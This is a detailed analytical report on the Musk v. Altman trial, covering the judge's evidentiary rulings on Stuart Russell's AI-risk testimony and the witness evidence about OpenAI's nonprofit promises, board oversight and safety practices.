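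The 1 to 3 percent was probably not Russell's own estimate. OpenAI had questioned him at a deposition on 2 December 2025, part of which appears in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. When asked whether there was a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the risk of extinction from AGI, he said that it was very difficult, partly because "we don't understand how these systems work". He mentioned the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate of 25 percent, but said he knew only that it was Acemoglu's best guess. He said that the numbers from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and from the heads of Anthropic, Google and Google DeepMind, were in the same range.

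A risk of 10 to 25 percent, spread evenly over ten years, is about 1 to 3 percent a year, so OpenAI's lawyer may have been converting other people's estimates to annual figures. This is a guess based on the arithmetic, but it fits what Musk's side told the judge.

Russell did defend one number at the deposition, the level of risk that humanity would accept as reasonable. He put it at about 1 in 100 million a year and compared it with the background risk from asteroids. A risk of 1 percent a year would be a million times higher. He argued that nothing the experts and chief executives had said gave any reason to think the true risk was close to the acceptable level.

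This is a better argument than the one OpenAI's lawyer attacked, because it requires the companies to show that their systems are safe and does not depend on a precise estimate of the danger. But it concerns what society should tolerate, whereas the jury had to decide what Musk and his co-founders had agreed.

### The rules of evidence

Three of the Federal Rules of Evidence governed the dispute. Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable. The legal claims determine which facts matter.

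Rule 403 allows a judge to exclude relevant evidence when the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value as proof. All useful evidence hurts one side, so prejudice is unfair only when it tempts jurors to decide for an improper reason, such as fear. The rule favours admitting evidence because the danger must outweigh the value substantially, not just slightly.

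Rule 702 lets experts give opinions on technical matters, while ordinary witnesses mostly describe what they saw and did. The party calling an expert must show that the witness is probably qualified, that the opinion will help the jury, and that it rests on sufficient facts and a reliable method. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told trial judges to check the reasoning behind a scientific opinion before the jury hears it, though the judges need not agree with its conclusion.

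The rule against hearsay also mattered. Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. An expert can rely on hearsay if other experts in the field reasonably would, but ordinarily cannot just pass it on to the jury. This limit protects the other side's right to cross-examine. OpenAI's lawyers could question Russell about an estimate of his own, but they could not ask Acemoglu how he had reached his.

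### The order of 25 March

Gonzalez Rogers gave her decision in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026). Russell had offered four opinions, and she let him give three of them:

| Russell's opinion | Allowed? | The judge's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI is powerful and will transform society | Yes | It related directly to Musk's theory of the case |
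| Without better understanding and control, AI carries substantial risks of misuse, malfunction and wider social effects | Yes | The same |
| Companies and governments have strong incentives to pursue AGI despite the dangers | Yes | Russell had long experience and cited the scale of private investment |
| If nobody deals with the risks adequately, they could become catastrophic | No | He relied on other people's probabilities, which could unfairly prejudice the jury |

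OpenAI had argued that none of this was relevant, since Russell had no opinion on its safety practices. The judge thought his evidence could still help jurors decide whether OpenAI had broken its commitments to Musk by pursuing profit. She also did not consider the first two opinions unfairly prejudicial, given that Musk had started a for-profit AI company himself. She did not explain the connection, but presumably a juror alarmed about AI would have as much reason to distrust Musk as to distrust OpenAI.

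She excluded the fourth opinion for two reasons. First, Musk's lawyers had confirmed that Russell did not adopt the extinction probabilities as his own, so he would only have been "a conduit or transmitter" for other people's statements. (She took the phrase from a criminal case, where defendants have a constitutional right to confront witnesses, but the ordinary rules on expert evidence lead to much the same result in a civil trial.) Second, she held under Rule 403 that the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed the opinion's value "to the extent it relies on unsupported assertions of such probabilities".

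Both of the judge's reasons are about the percentages, but she excluded the whole opinion, even though Russell's one-sentence summary of it contains no percentage. She could have barred the numbers and let him say that badly managed AI might end in catastrophe. The weakest point of the ruling is that she did not explain why she went further.

Gonzalez Rogers was willing to admit uncertain numbers. In the same order she admitted the evidence of C. Paul Wazzan, Musk's damages expert, who attributed 50 to 75 percent of OpenAI's value to Musk's contributions. The defendants objected that he had no accepted method. She answered that he had listed the factors behind his range, such as Musk's share of the early funding and the stake the founders had proposed for him in 2017, and had explained how they led to it. She said OpenAI could challenge the result in front of the jury. Wazzan's range was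 highly debatable, but he stood behind it and explained it. Russell could not have done that with the extinction figures, because he did not think anyone knew how to calculate them.

The hearsay rule also excluded some evidence about OpenAI itself. Musk's lawyers wanted to use social media posts from 17 May 2024 in which a former OpenAI executive gave his reasons for leaving. The date matches a well-known series of posts by Jan Leike, who had helped lead the company's research on controlling very capable AI and complained that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Musk's lawyers said they were offering the posts only to show why Musk had not discovered OpenAI's transformation sooner. The judge replied that, by his own account, Musk had concluded in 2023 that OpenAI had changed, a year before the posts. But she allowed deposition testimony from Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley,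 two former directors, about an article they had written on AI regulation. They were witnesses in the case and could be questioned about what they had written.

Lawyers had to warn their witnesses about these rulings. *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman Mar 16 2026* (2026) allowed the judge to strike the entire testimony of a witness who ignored one. It also allowed either side to ask her to reconsider excluded evidence if the other side "opens the door" to it, but only with the jury out of the room.

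### The exchange of 30 April

On 28 April, his first day on the witness stand, Musk told the jurors that AI "could kill us all" (Fortune, 2026). Two days later, before the jurors came in, his lawyer Steven Molo asked the judge to let Russell discuss AI's gravest risks. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed.

Molo said it was "more than a little ironic" to keep the jury from understanding risks that science accepts. Gonzalez Rogers answered that Russell could testify to "the risks I've found credible". When Molo insisted that the extinction scenarios were real risks, she said, "I believe you may believe that." He replied that many experts around the world agreed with him, Russell foremost among them, and that "we all could die because of AI".

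The judge then turned to Musk's own AI company, and reports of her wording differ. NTD quoted her as finding it ironic that Musk, despite these risks, "is eviscerating a company that's in the exact space". The Associated Press's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (Ortutay, 2026) has "creating a company", as does TechRadar's *This is a real risk, we all could die*. The local broadcaster KQED also had "creating", according to eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026).

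"Creating" is almost certainly right, because the irony was that Musk was building the thing his lawyer had just described as deadly. It would not be ironic for a man who feared AI to tear an AI company apart. NTD's reporter also got the judge's surname wrong in the first sentence, which suggests haste.

The reports also differ on her next remark. Ortutay's Associated Press report quotes her as saying that people "don't want to put the future of humanity into Mr. Musk's hands". TechRadar has "some people", and in NTD's version she only suspects that "plenty of people" feel this way. The Associated Press's shorter quotation makes her sound as if she were stating a fact about public opinion. The other two read more like an aside, and in both she immediately added that the court would not go into the matter.

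The accounts agree closely on the statement that followed. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," the judge said, and it was also not about whether AI had damaged humanity. She said such a trial might happen one day "in a federal court in this country", but she would not let this one get sidetracked. In NTD's version, she began by conceding, "There are risks, sure," which the shorter reports leave out.

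The judge found Russell qualified to testify about AI's risks, admitted most of what he wanted to say about them, and acknowledged from the bench that they existed. But she refused to let the trial become an argument about how bad they might get. TechRadar was wrong to summarise the exchange as the judge shutting down claims that AI could pose a real-world threat.

Her reasons seem to have shifted since March, when she objected mainly to probabilities that no witness would defend. On 30 April Molo was not relying on probabilities, as far as the reports show, and she answered with a point about the scope of the trial. She had also cited Musk's AI company in the March order as a reason to admit evidence of risk, but now she brought it up while refusing to admit more. NTD also quotes her as saying that "it doesn't matter", so the remark may have been irritation and not part of her reasoning.

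Her comment about a future trial has no legal force, because she was not ruling on any claim and a trial judge's remarks do not bind other courts. She did not say who might bring such a case or under what law.

### What Russell told the jury

Russell, the only expert Musk called to discuss the technology itself, testified on Monday 4 May. He charged $5,000 an hour, according to *Worries About AI's Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*, an Associated Press report in SecurityWeek.

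Russell began with harm to individuals. He said that discrimination by algorithms was "much more widespread" than people expected and that AI systems could reinforce delusions, such as the belief that Vladimir Putin is an alien. AIChief, which republished part of The Verge's live coverage, reported that he then moved on to society as a whole. He expected AI to take jobs on a large scale and said that computer science students were already having trouble finding work. OpenAI's lawyer objected that this was speculation, and the judge asked Musk's side to move on. Russell also mentioned misinformation, cybersecurity and misalignment, which is when an AI system pursues goals that its makers did not intend.

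Russell's testimony about competition was more useful to Musk. He told the court that the first company to develop AGI would have "a very big advantage" and that its lead would grow. A company that slows down to be careful therefore risks losing everything to one that does not. eWeek compared this with a 2025 report by the research institute RAND, which modelled the competition as a prisoner's dilemma, where each participant does better by speeding up, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if everyone slowed down. Russell said that there was a "tension between the pursuit of AGI and safety". According to the Associated Press, he also said that the winner-take-all struggle was itself threatening humanity, which was quite close to the opinion the judge had excluded.

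Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported that Musk had told the jury that safety required the people building AGI to be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns". Russell's account of the race partly supported this, because investors who expect a return add to the pressure to move quickly. But his third opinion covered governments as well as companies. If governments, which have no shareholders, would also race for AGI, removing the profit motive would not remove the danger. A nonprofit laboratory that believed it had to beat Google would face much of the same pressure.

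On cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyers showed that little of Russell's testimony concerned the company. He had not assessed its corporate structure or internal safety policies. He could say that the race for AGI was dangerous, but he could not point to an OpenAI decision that had broken a promise to Musk. The judge had known about this gap in March and had not considered it a reason to exclude him. The jury therefore had to decide how much weight to give his evidence, and it cannot have carried much weight on the question of breach. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, witnesses with direct knowledge of OpenAI, including the safety researcher and board member Zico Kolter, testified about the company's practices.

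### Was the ruling right?

The main argument for the ruling is that no claim in the case required proof that AI was dangerous. Musk had to show that he gave money on certain terms, that OpenAI broke them, and that he sued in time. A 26 percent chance of extinction within ten years would not make any of these more likely, but it might affect the jurors. OpenAI's lawyer had a sound point when he said that they might worry about their families, because extinction, unlike the dangers in most trials, would include them. OpenAI would presumably have called its own experts in reply, and the jury would have spent days on a question that AI researchers have not settled.

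On the other side, the founders' fear of AI bore on the central factual dispute, whether Musk had made the nonprofit form a condition of his gifts. A donor who believes that a profit-seeking AGI company might kill everyone has an obvious motive to insist on a nonprofit. Evidence of that fear therefore makes it somewhat more probable that Musk attached conditions, which is all that Rule 401 requires.

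But this argument depends on what the founders believed in 2015, not on whether they were right, and the founders themselves were the best witnesses to their beliefs. This is why Musk could tell the jury that AI might kill everyone while Russell, who knows far more about the subject, could not. Musk was explaining why he had acted, whereas Russell would have been telling the jurors that the danger was real. The distinction is reasonable, though it looks odd from outside the courtroom.

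The Associated Press suggested that Musk had "managed to skirt" the judge's guidance, but he made his starkest remark two days before she spoke to Molo, and he was entitled to describe his own motives. His prediction that AI would be smarter than any human as soon as the following year is harder to defend as a description of his motives, since he was not testifying as an expert.

Still, the distinction does not justify everything the judge excluded. OpenAI questioned whether Musk's fear was sincere. In her closing argument, Sarah Eddy asked why he had launched a for-profit competitor if he really believed that AGI belonged in a nonprofit. When one side suggests that a fear is a pretext, it helps the jury to know that leading scientists share it, and Russell could have said so without mentioning a percentage. The risk of prejudice was also smaller than usual because the jury was only advisory.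 A narrower order that excluded the probabilities but allowed the bare opinion would probably have been better.

Allowing discussion of extinction risk would not have changed much. The jurors had already heard about extinction from Musk, and protesters against both him and Altman regularly gathered outside the courthouse. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the unresolved questions about AI's dangers as a backdrop to the whole trial.

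The less anyone understands an AI system, the harder it is to prove in court how dangerous it is. Russell said in his deposition that the risk was hard to quantify partly because nobody understands how the systems work. A regulator could treat that ignorance as a reason for caution, but under Rule 702 it counts against the expert, because the side that calls him has to show that his method is reliable.

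Musk is unlikely to overturn the verdict on this ground. Appeal courts give trial judges wide discretion over evidence, and they do not order a new trial over a mistake that made no difference to the result. The jury decided only that Musk had sued too late, and nothing Russell might have said about extinction would have been relevant to when Musk learned what OpenAI was doing. After the verdict Musk called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge", but he was complaining about the deadline. He wrote that she had given a "free license to loot charities" to anyone who could keep the looting quiet for a few years.

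## What the jury heard about the promise and about safety at OpenAI

The jurors heard more than twenty witnesses over eleven days and saw hundreds of exhibits before deciding that Musk had sued too late, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), a local news outlet in northern California. Most of the evidence was about whether OpenAI's founders had promised Musk a nonprofit and then broken the promise. Much of it also touched on safety, because each side wanted to show that the other could not be trusted with powerful AI.

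Jurors could watch a live witness under cross-examination. A deposition is also sworn, and lawyers for both sides can question the witness, but the jury sees only the passages that the lawyers choose to play. Emails and private notes are not sworn, but they are valuable as evidence because people wrote them at the time of the events, usually with no trial in mind. The hearsay rule does not stop a party from using an opponent's own words against him.

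### Musk's account and the emails of 2017

Musk was the first witness and testified live on three days. He said he had known of early discussions about a for-profit, but that Altman had reassured him OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, Reuters reported. *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026) describes how Musk, by his own account, went from enthusiasm about his co-founders to losing confidence in them. By late 2022 he was worried that Altman was trying to "steal the charity". OpenAI's lawyers denied that anyone had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever.

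The documents were better evidence than Musk's recollection, although he is a direct witness to what he intended. A trust depends on the intention a donor showed when making the gift, and ten years later Musk had a strong incentive to remember his terms as clear.

Musk's best documents were the replies to his ultimatum of 20 September 2017 about keeping the nonprofit. Judge Gonzalez Rogers quoted several assurances, including Altman's enthusiastic email to Musk, in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. Altman told Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between the two sides, that he was "great with keeping non-profit". Brockman also sent his assurance through her. As late as January 2018, Brockman was telling Musk that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit because "the moral high ground" was its biggest tool.

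These messages prove that Altman and Brockman knew what Musk wanted and encouraged him to think he was getting it. They are weaker proof of a binding promise, because someone can be enthusiastic about a structure and later change his mind, and someone who says he will try his best may still fail. They also came too late to explain Musk's early donations. An assurance in September 2017 cannot have persuaded him to give money in 2016, though it may show what everyone already understood. By the judge's figures, Musk gave just under $10 million after he left the board in February 2018, so he had given at least $28 million of his $38 million by then, much of it before the ultimatum.

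The jury also saw texts from 2022, when news reports suggested that Microsoft might invest more. Musk told Altman the situation felt like "a bait and switch", and Altman replied, "I agree this feels bad," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Altman added that Musk had turned down OpenAI's offer of shares in the capped-profit company. Altman conceded that things looked bad, but he did not admit that anyone had broken a promise.

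### Brockman's notes

The most damaging documents came from Brockman's private files, which Musk's side obtained before trial and called a diary. In September 2017 Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He wrote that accepting Musk's terms would ruin "the economics" and the founders' ability to choose their leader.

On 6 November, weeks after the assurances to Musk, he wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", by which the founders meant a public benefit corporation. He wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He expected a nasty fight, in which Musk would "correctly" say that they had not been honest with him. He wrote that taking the nonprofit from Musk and converting it without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Days later he wrote that "it would be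 nice to be making the billions".

The day after the judge's January order, OpenAI published longer extracts from the notes, with its own reading of them, in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). According to the company, when Musk asked Brockman and Sutskever to "commit", he wanted them to give him two more board seats, agree not to quit for a period, and sign a promise not to recruit OpenAI's staff if they left. The company says they never agreed, because they thought it would be deceptive to accept those terms and then create a for-profit without him. On this reading, the notes record their decision not to make a false promise.

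The longer text partly supports OpenAI. Right after the line about a lie, Brockman drafted a more honest statement, that they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went. He also noted Sutskever's view that they had a moral duty to keep Musk and try to make the nonprofit work. But the printed extracts do not mention the board seats or the promise not to recruit, so that part of the explanation depends on OpenAI's commentary. The word "correctly" also still stands when read in context.

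The notes are strong evidence of what Brockman was thinking, which would have mattered most to the fraud claims that Musk had dropped. The breach of trust claim depended on what terms Musk had attached to his money. Brockman's guilty conscience suggests that he thought Musk had some claim on the nonprofit. But he twice described the wrong as converting the nonprofit *without him*, which sounds more like cheating a partner than breaking a charity's terms.

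*Musk v. Altman live updates* (Dworetzky and Harris, 2026) reported that Brockman testified live that OpenAI's mission had always been his first goal. His notes do include worries about the mission, and in one entry he asked whether the founders wanted to be "the people who bring elon to control of the AGI", according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. He seems to have cared about both the mission and the money. The Mendocino Voice pointed out that he has since made about $30 billion.

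### What Musk wanted for himself

OpenAI's main answer was that Musk had been happy with a for-profit as long as he controlled it. Gonzalez Rogers had written in January that Musk insisted throughout the 2017 talks that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor". OpenAI published notes of a September 2017 call that are especially awkward for Musk, because he used the phrase to describe a B-corp or an ordinary company. He said the founders needed to work out how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor".

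In context, Musk was describing the for-profit he had in mind. He said the nonprofit should still exist "in some form", which is roughly the arrangement OpenAI has now. OpenAI says he set up a public benefit corporation for it shortly after the call.

Sutskever confirmed the outline in live testimony. After OpenAI's software beat an elite human player at a video game in August 2017, the founders realised they would need far more computing power and began discussing "lots of outlandish ideas" for getting it. According to Piedmont Exedra (2026), Sutskever said Musk did not object to a for-profit but insisted on control and most of the economic benefit. Sutskever is a fairly credible witness on this point because he also gave evidence that hurt Altman.

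Altman, also testifying live, said the founders believed that no single person should control AGI and that Musk was a poor fit for the company, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that Altman also said Musk had wanted his control to pass to his children when he died. Musk did not deny seeking a majority stake and four of the seven board seats, but he said his share would have shrunk as new investors came in, as it had at Tesla. OpenAI answered that he had given no assurance that he would ever give up his board majority.

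The plan to merge OpenAI into Tesla was clearest in emails from Zilis, whom Musk's own lawyers called to the stand. In September 2017 she told the head of Musk's family office that Brockman and Sutskever would not let Musk, or anyone, have control. "You and I can argue that's stupid all we want," she wrote. In other messages she argued that Tesla would solve the funding problem at once and that "burying this in Tesla" would have a "stealth advantage". A secret laboratory inside a listed carmaker would have met neither of the two terms on which Musk was suing. The quotations come from live coverage for The Verge by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who also noticed that her answers in court often differed slightly from her deposition, so the emails are better evidence than her memory.

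Musk had a reasonable reply to some of this. A donor who proposes new terms for his gift and fails to get agreement has not given up the original ones. Musk gave his ultimatum after the talks about control had broken down, and in it he told the others to either keep the nonprofit or leave. OpenAI could say that he returned to the nonprofit only because he could not have the company. That may well be true, but a donor can attach a condition to a gift for selfish reasons.

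The evidence that Musk had attached any condition was weaker. OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption disclosed no agreement with him. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that Musk had never contacted him to complain that Microsoft's investments broke any special terms (Quartz, 2026). This testimony helped Microsoft, which was liable only if it knew of a breach, but it is weak evidence of what Musk and Altman had agreed in private.

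### An expert on nonprofits

Musk's lawyers also needed to show that OpenAI had departed from its purpose. They called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to testify live about how nonprofits normally behave. He charged $1,500 an hour and had never been an expert witness before. He had no first-hand knowledge of OpenAI. Molo asked him to assume facts that Musk's side hoped to prove, and Schizer gave his opinion of them.

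On those assumptions, he said, the nonprofit had given up significant value to others in Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 and again in the 2025 restructuring. Both times, it had failed to properly assess what it was getting in return, Piedmont Exedra reported.

Nadella testified that under the early agreements, Microsoft had no rights to OpenAI's technology once it reached AGI. The most powerful systems would therefore have stayed outside the commercial deal. The 2025 restructuring gave Microsoft those rights and removed the cap on its returns. Microsoft had also won the right to place 20 of its employees inside OpenAI and to take part in major decisions that affected its commercial use of the technology. Nadella defended the terms as the reward for a large risk and said OpenAI had kept the right to sell its technology too.

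Microsoft's lawyer Randall Jackson made the other side's best point when he asked Schizer whether there was any part of its mission that the nonprofit could not afford. Its stake was by then worth an estimated $200 billion. Schizer answered that the nonprofit could have had more money if the board had done its job.

Both could be right, since a charity can become very rich and still have sold too cheaply. But Schizer's criticism was about whether the nonprofit's directors had protected its interests, which is not quite what Musk was suing over. Even if the nonprofit had negotiated better terms with Microsoft, it would still have licensed its technology to a commercial company. In closing arguments, Molo connected the two issues by arguing that Microsoft's $13 billion had allowed Altman and Brockman to enrich themselves, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches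 to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

### Safety reviews and the board of 2023

Musk's side used OpenAI's safety record mainly to attack Altman's honesty and to argue that the nonprofit no longer controlled the business. Six former insiders gave the main evidence, and several had reasons to favour one side:

| Witness | How the jury heard the evidence | Connection to the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Mira Murati, former chief technology officer | Recorded deposition | Briefly replaced Altman as chief executive in 2023 |
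| Ilya Sutskever, former chief scientist and director | Live | Owns about $7 billion of OpenAI and runs another AI company |
| Helen Toner, former director | Recorded deposition | Voted to dismiss Altman and then left the board |
| Tasha McCauley, former director | Recorded deposition | Voted to dismiss Altman and then left the board |
| Shivon Zilis, former director | Live | Worked for Musk and has children with him |
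| Rosie Campbell, former safety researcher | Live | Left when OpenAI dissolved her team |

The most specific allegation concerned a new model that Big Technology identified as GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in late 2023. OpenAI's internal deployment safety board reviewed new models before release, but Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided this one did not need to go through the board. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that one of the lawyers asked whether Altman had been telling the truth. She answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*.

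Altman had spoken to Murati herself, so this is good evidence that he misinformed her, though not necessarily that he meant to. It does not prove that the model skipped the review. Molo went beyond this evidence when he asked Schizer to assume that Altman had released the model with no safety review at all. Sutskever had made a similar complaint to the board in 2023, but he said at his deposition in October 2025 that he had taken the story from Murati, so his account does not independently support hers. He did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board.

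The evidence about ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 was firmer. Toner said she learned of it from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed. Robertson and colleagues reported her conclusion that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". Daily Journal described her account as part of a wider pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight. Zilis, who was also on the board then, testified that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of warning. Toner had no evident reason to help Musk, and both women were describing their own experience. The jury could safely have found that OpenAI released its most important product without telling the directors who were supposed to oversee it, though that would not settle whether ChatGPT was safe to release.

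Sutskever gave the fullest account of why the board dismissed Altman a year later. At the other directors' request, he had prepared a 52-page document accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe AGI. The board voted 4–0 to remove him. Reuters first reports that Sutskever spent about a year gathering evidence, but later in the same article says he had only been considering Altman's removal for that long, which matches his deposition. Sutskever's testimony is more persuasive because he owns shares in OpenAI and could lose a great deal of money if the company were harmed.

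McCauley said she joined the board believing OpenAI's structure would help it resist pressure from investors. By 2023 the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and she was worried because the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. The release of GPT-4 in India was another of the board's warning signs, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. But Toner said no single incident led to the CEO's dismissal.

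She was also one of the few witnesses to discuss how good the safety reviews were. She compared building AI models to alchemy, because developers combine things and see what happens. She said there was no clear-cut way to test the result for safety, though the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. If she is right, a model could pass every review OpenAI had and still be dangerous, so proving that Altman had skipped one would show less about whether a model was safe than it seems to.

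### How OpenAI's side answered

Some of the testimony that most helped OpenAI came from its critics. Murati said that Altman had told different people opposite things and was "creating chaos" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). (Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that she said this about Musk, which looks like a mistake.) But she had also wanted Altman back, because the directors had not followed a trustworthy process and OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever voted to reinstate him for a similar reason and called it "a Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt. He also confirmed that after the dismissal the remaining directors had discussed a merger in which Anthropic, a rival company, would take over OpenAI's leadership.

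So a witness could consistently believe that Altman was dishonest and that removing him had been a mistake. Their reversal is not evidence that the original complaints were false. Murati's text telling Altman during those days that things were "very bad" inspired countless memes, Fortune (2026) reported, but it proved nothing about safety either way.

Altman told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." He also argued that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop AI that was both safe and powerful. He had direct knowledge of the conversations at issue, but he was a defendant whose job was at stake.

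OpenAI could not use what might have been its strongest reply, the law firm WilmerHale's investigation of Altman's dismissal, carried out after his return. At Musk's request, Judge Gonzalez Rogers barred defence witnesses from telling the jury that a prominent firm had carried out an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied. They could say only that the company had consulted lawyers. She understandably wanted to avoid a separate trial about the investigation. But Zilis then testified that the firm had not told the public what really happened, so the jurors heard a criticism of the investigation without hearing its findings.

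Campbell's testimony was about the years after the crisis. She had worked on a team that studied the risks of AGI and how OpenAI should prepare for them. The company became more focused on products, she said, and the directors who joined after Altman's return did not have the same safety experience as those they replaced. In late 2024 OpenAI told her that it was dissolving her team. Sutskever described the end of another group, the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping extremely powerful AI under control. He called this "the most important work for the long term", and said OpenAI had disbanded the team soon after he left in May 2024. (In Piedmont Exedra's account of Campbell's evidence, that happened at the end of the year.)

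The team's work may have continued after the team closed, because OpenAI offered its members other jobs and could have spread the work among other groups. Campbell thought the mission would be difficult to achieve without the team. OpenAI's lawyers suggested to her that developing AI required enormous computing power, which Microsoft had supplied. She agreed that commercial products needed that power but said the mission did not necessarily need it. TechCrunch noted that OpenAI publishes evaluations of its models and a safety framework, but the company declined to tell the publication how it now approaches AGI alignment.

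All but one of the members of the foundation's board still sit on the company's board, and The Mendocino Voice judged that the foundation's board could therefore overrule the company's only in theory. That is a little strong, because directors can act differently when they owe duties to a charity. But the arrangement does little to address Toner and McCauley's complaint that the people overseeing the business had depended on its chief executive for information. Altman sits on both boards, and the same article describes him as chairing them, but Bret Taylor testified as the foundation's chairman.

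### Musk as a guardian of safety

OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, tried to show that Musk's fears about AI grew sharper when somebody else was in charge, as Axios put it. Savitt did not dispute the warnings themselves. Musk had testified that AI could end up "killing us all" if profit-seekers controlled it, but he then acknowledged that xAI, which he launched in 2023, is a for-profit company. Musk did not have to say much more, because SpaceX, which had recently bought xAI, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and securities rules restrict what a company's leaders can say during that period.

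The admission is hard to reconcile with his principle. Musk could argue that once OpenAI had gone commercial, a for-profit rival was the only practical way to compete, but OpenAI had nearly the same reason for taking Microsoft's money.

Savitt also asked what Musk knew about safety at OpenAI. Musk replied that a company seeking profit could not be safe. By that reasoning, his own company, xAI, could not be safe either. When Savitt mentioned OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities, limits and safety tests, Musk asked, "Why would it be a card?" xAI publishes similar documents, called "model cards". The exchange suggests that Musk based his view of OpenAI's safety on its corporate form, not on knowledge of its practices.

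Musk had tried to keep xAI out of the case. In March the judge ruled that xAI's corporate structure and its competition with OpenAI were highly relevant, because Musk's credibility and financial motives were in question, but she would not allow a mini-trial about the company. At trial Musk also tried and failed to exclude xAI's safety record, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026).

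The jury heard little about xAI's safety record. Axios reported that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had posted racist messages and generated sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented, but that none of this had come up by the middle of the first week. Savitt had only suggested that Grok's training data included racist and sexist material. Musk answered that reading such things does not make a person racist or sexist. OpenAI's lawyers later got Campbell, Musk's own witness, to agree that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. She called this a "speculative opinion", so it proves little about xAI, but it was awkward for Musk that the jury heard it from her.

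Musk also conceded under oath that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, according to AI Law Wiki. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so that the new model picks up some of the older one's abilities at much lower cost. The admission is about as reliable as testimony gets, because he made it live and against his own interest. It shows that xAI had used the work of a company he was accusing of recklessness to compete in the race he said he feared, but not that xAI's models were less safe than OpenAI's.

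Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, testified in person about a 2018 staff meeting at which Musk explained that he was leaving and wanted to develop AGI faster on his own. Achiam said he told Musk that a race would be unsafe, and Musk called him a "jackass". Achiam's colleagues later gave him a small trophy with a golden jackass on it, Local News Matters reported. Achiam works for the defendant, and his story is better evidence of Musk's temper than of his considered views. It is still relevant because Musk was asking the court to protect the public from a race for AGI, and a safety researcher had warned him in person about the danger of one.

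Musk's $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets in February 2025 raised a similar difficulty. The offer was in writing and nobody disputed that Musk had made it, but it invited doubt about his motives because it came less than a year after he first sued to keep OpenAI a charity. Musk asked the judge to exclude it along with the other evidence about xAI, and she refused.

A more generous explanation is that a high outside bid makes it harder for insiders to take over a charity's assets cheaply, and the charity would have received the money. This would fit Schizer's complaint that the nonprofit got too little for what it gave up. But a sale would have ended the nonprofit's control of the technology just as surely as the conversion Musk was trying to stop. When OpenAI restructured eight months later, the foundation received shares worth about $130 billion on paper, more than Musk's group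 had offered, though OpenAI's value had also risen in the meantime.

### The public record and its gaps

Without the lawsuit, Brockman's notes would probably still be private. Toner had already described parts of the 2023 crisis on a podcast in 2024, but in the lawsuit she repeated them under oath, and OpenAI's lawyers could question her. Reporters and researchers can now check such accounts against the emails in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). James Rubinowitz, who teaches a course on AI in litigation at Cardozo School of Law, told The Mendocino Voice that OpenAI had won but left "the worst documentary evidence about its governance" permanently in public view.

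Musk also came across badly at the trial. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026), said the trial was a reminder of how much the future of AI depends on a few powerful people and their rivalries.

The record is also one-sided in places, because the lawyers chose evidence to help their clients. OpenAI's witnesses could say that the company had negotiated its restructuring with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, but Musk's lawyers persuaded the judge to exclude the fact that neither had objected. Her reason was sound, since nobody from either office was going to testify and Musk's lawyers would have had no one to cross-examine about a press release. But the jury had to consider whether OpenAI had betrayed a charity without hearing what the two officials responsible for supervising that charity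 had decided.

Many of the facts also remain in dispute. MLex's *Musk replies to Altman's US counterclaims about OpenAI breakup, other disputes* (2026) reported that in August 2026, three months after the verdict, Musk filed a response to 127 allegations in OpenAI's counterclaims and denied that he had been "incensed" when he left the board in 2018.

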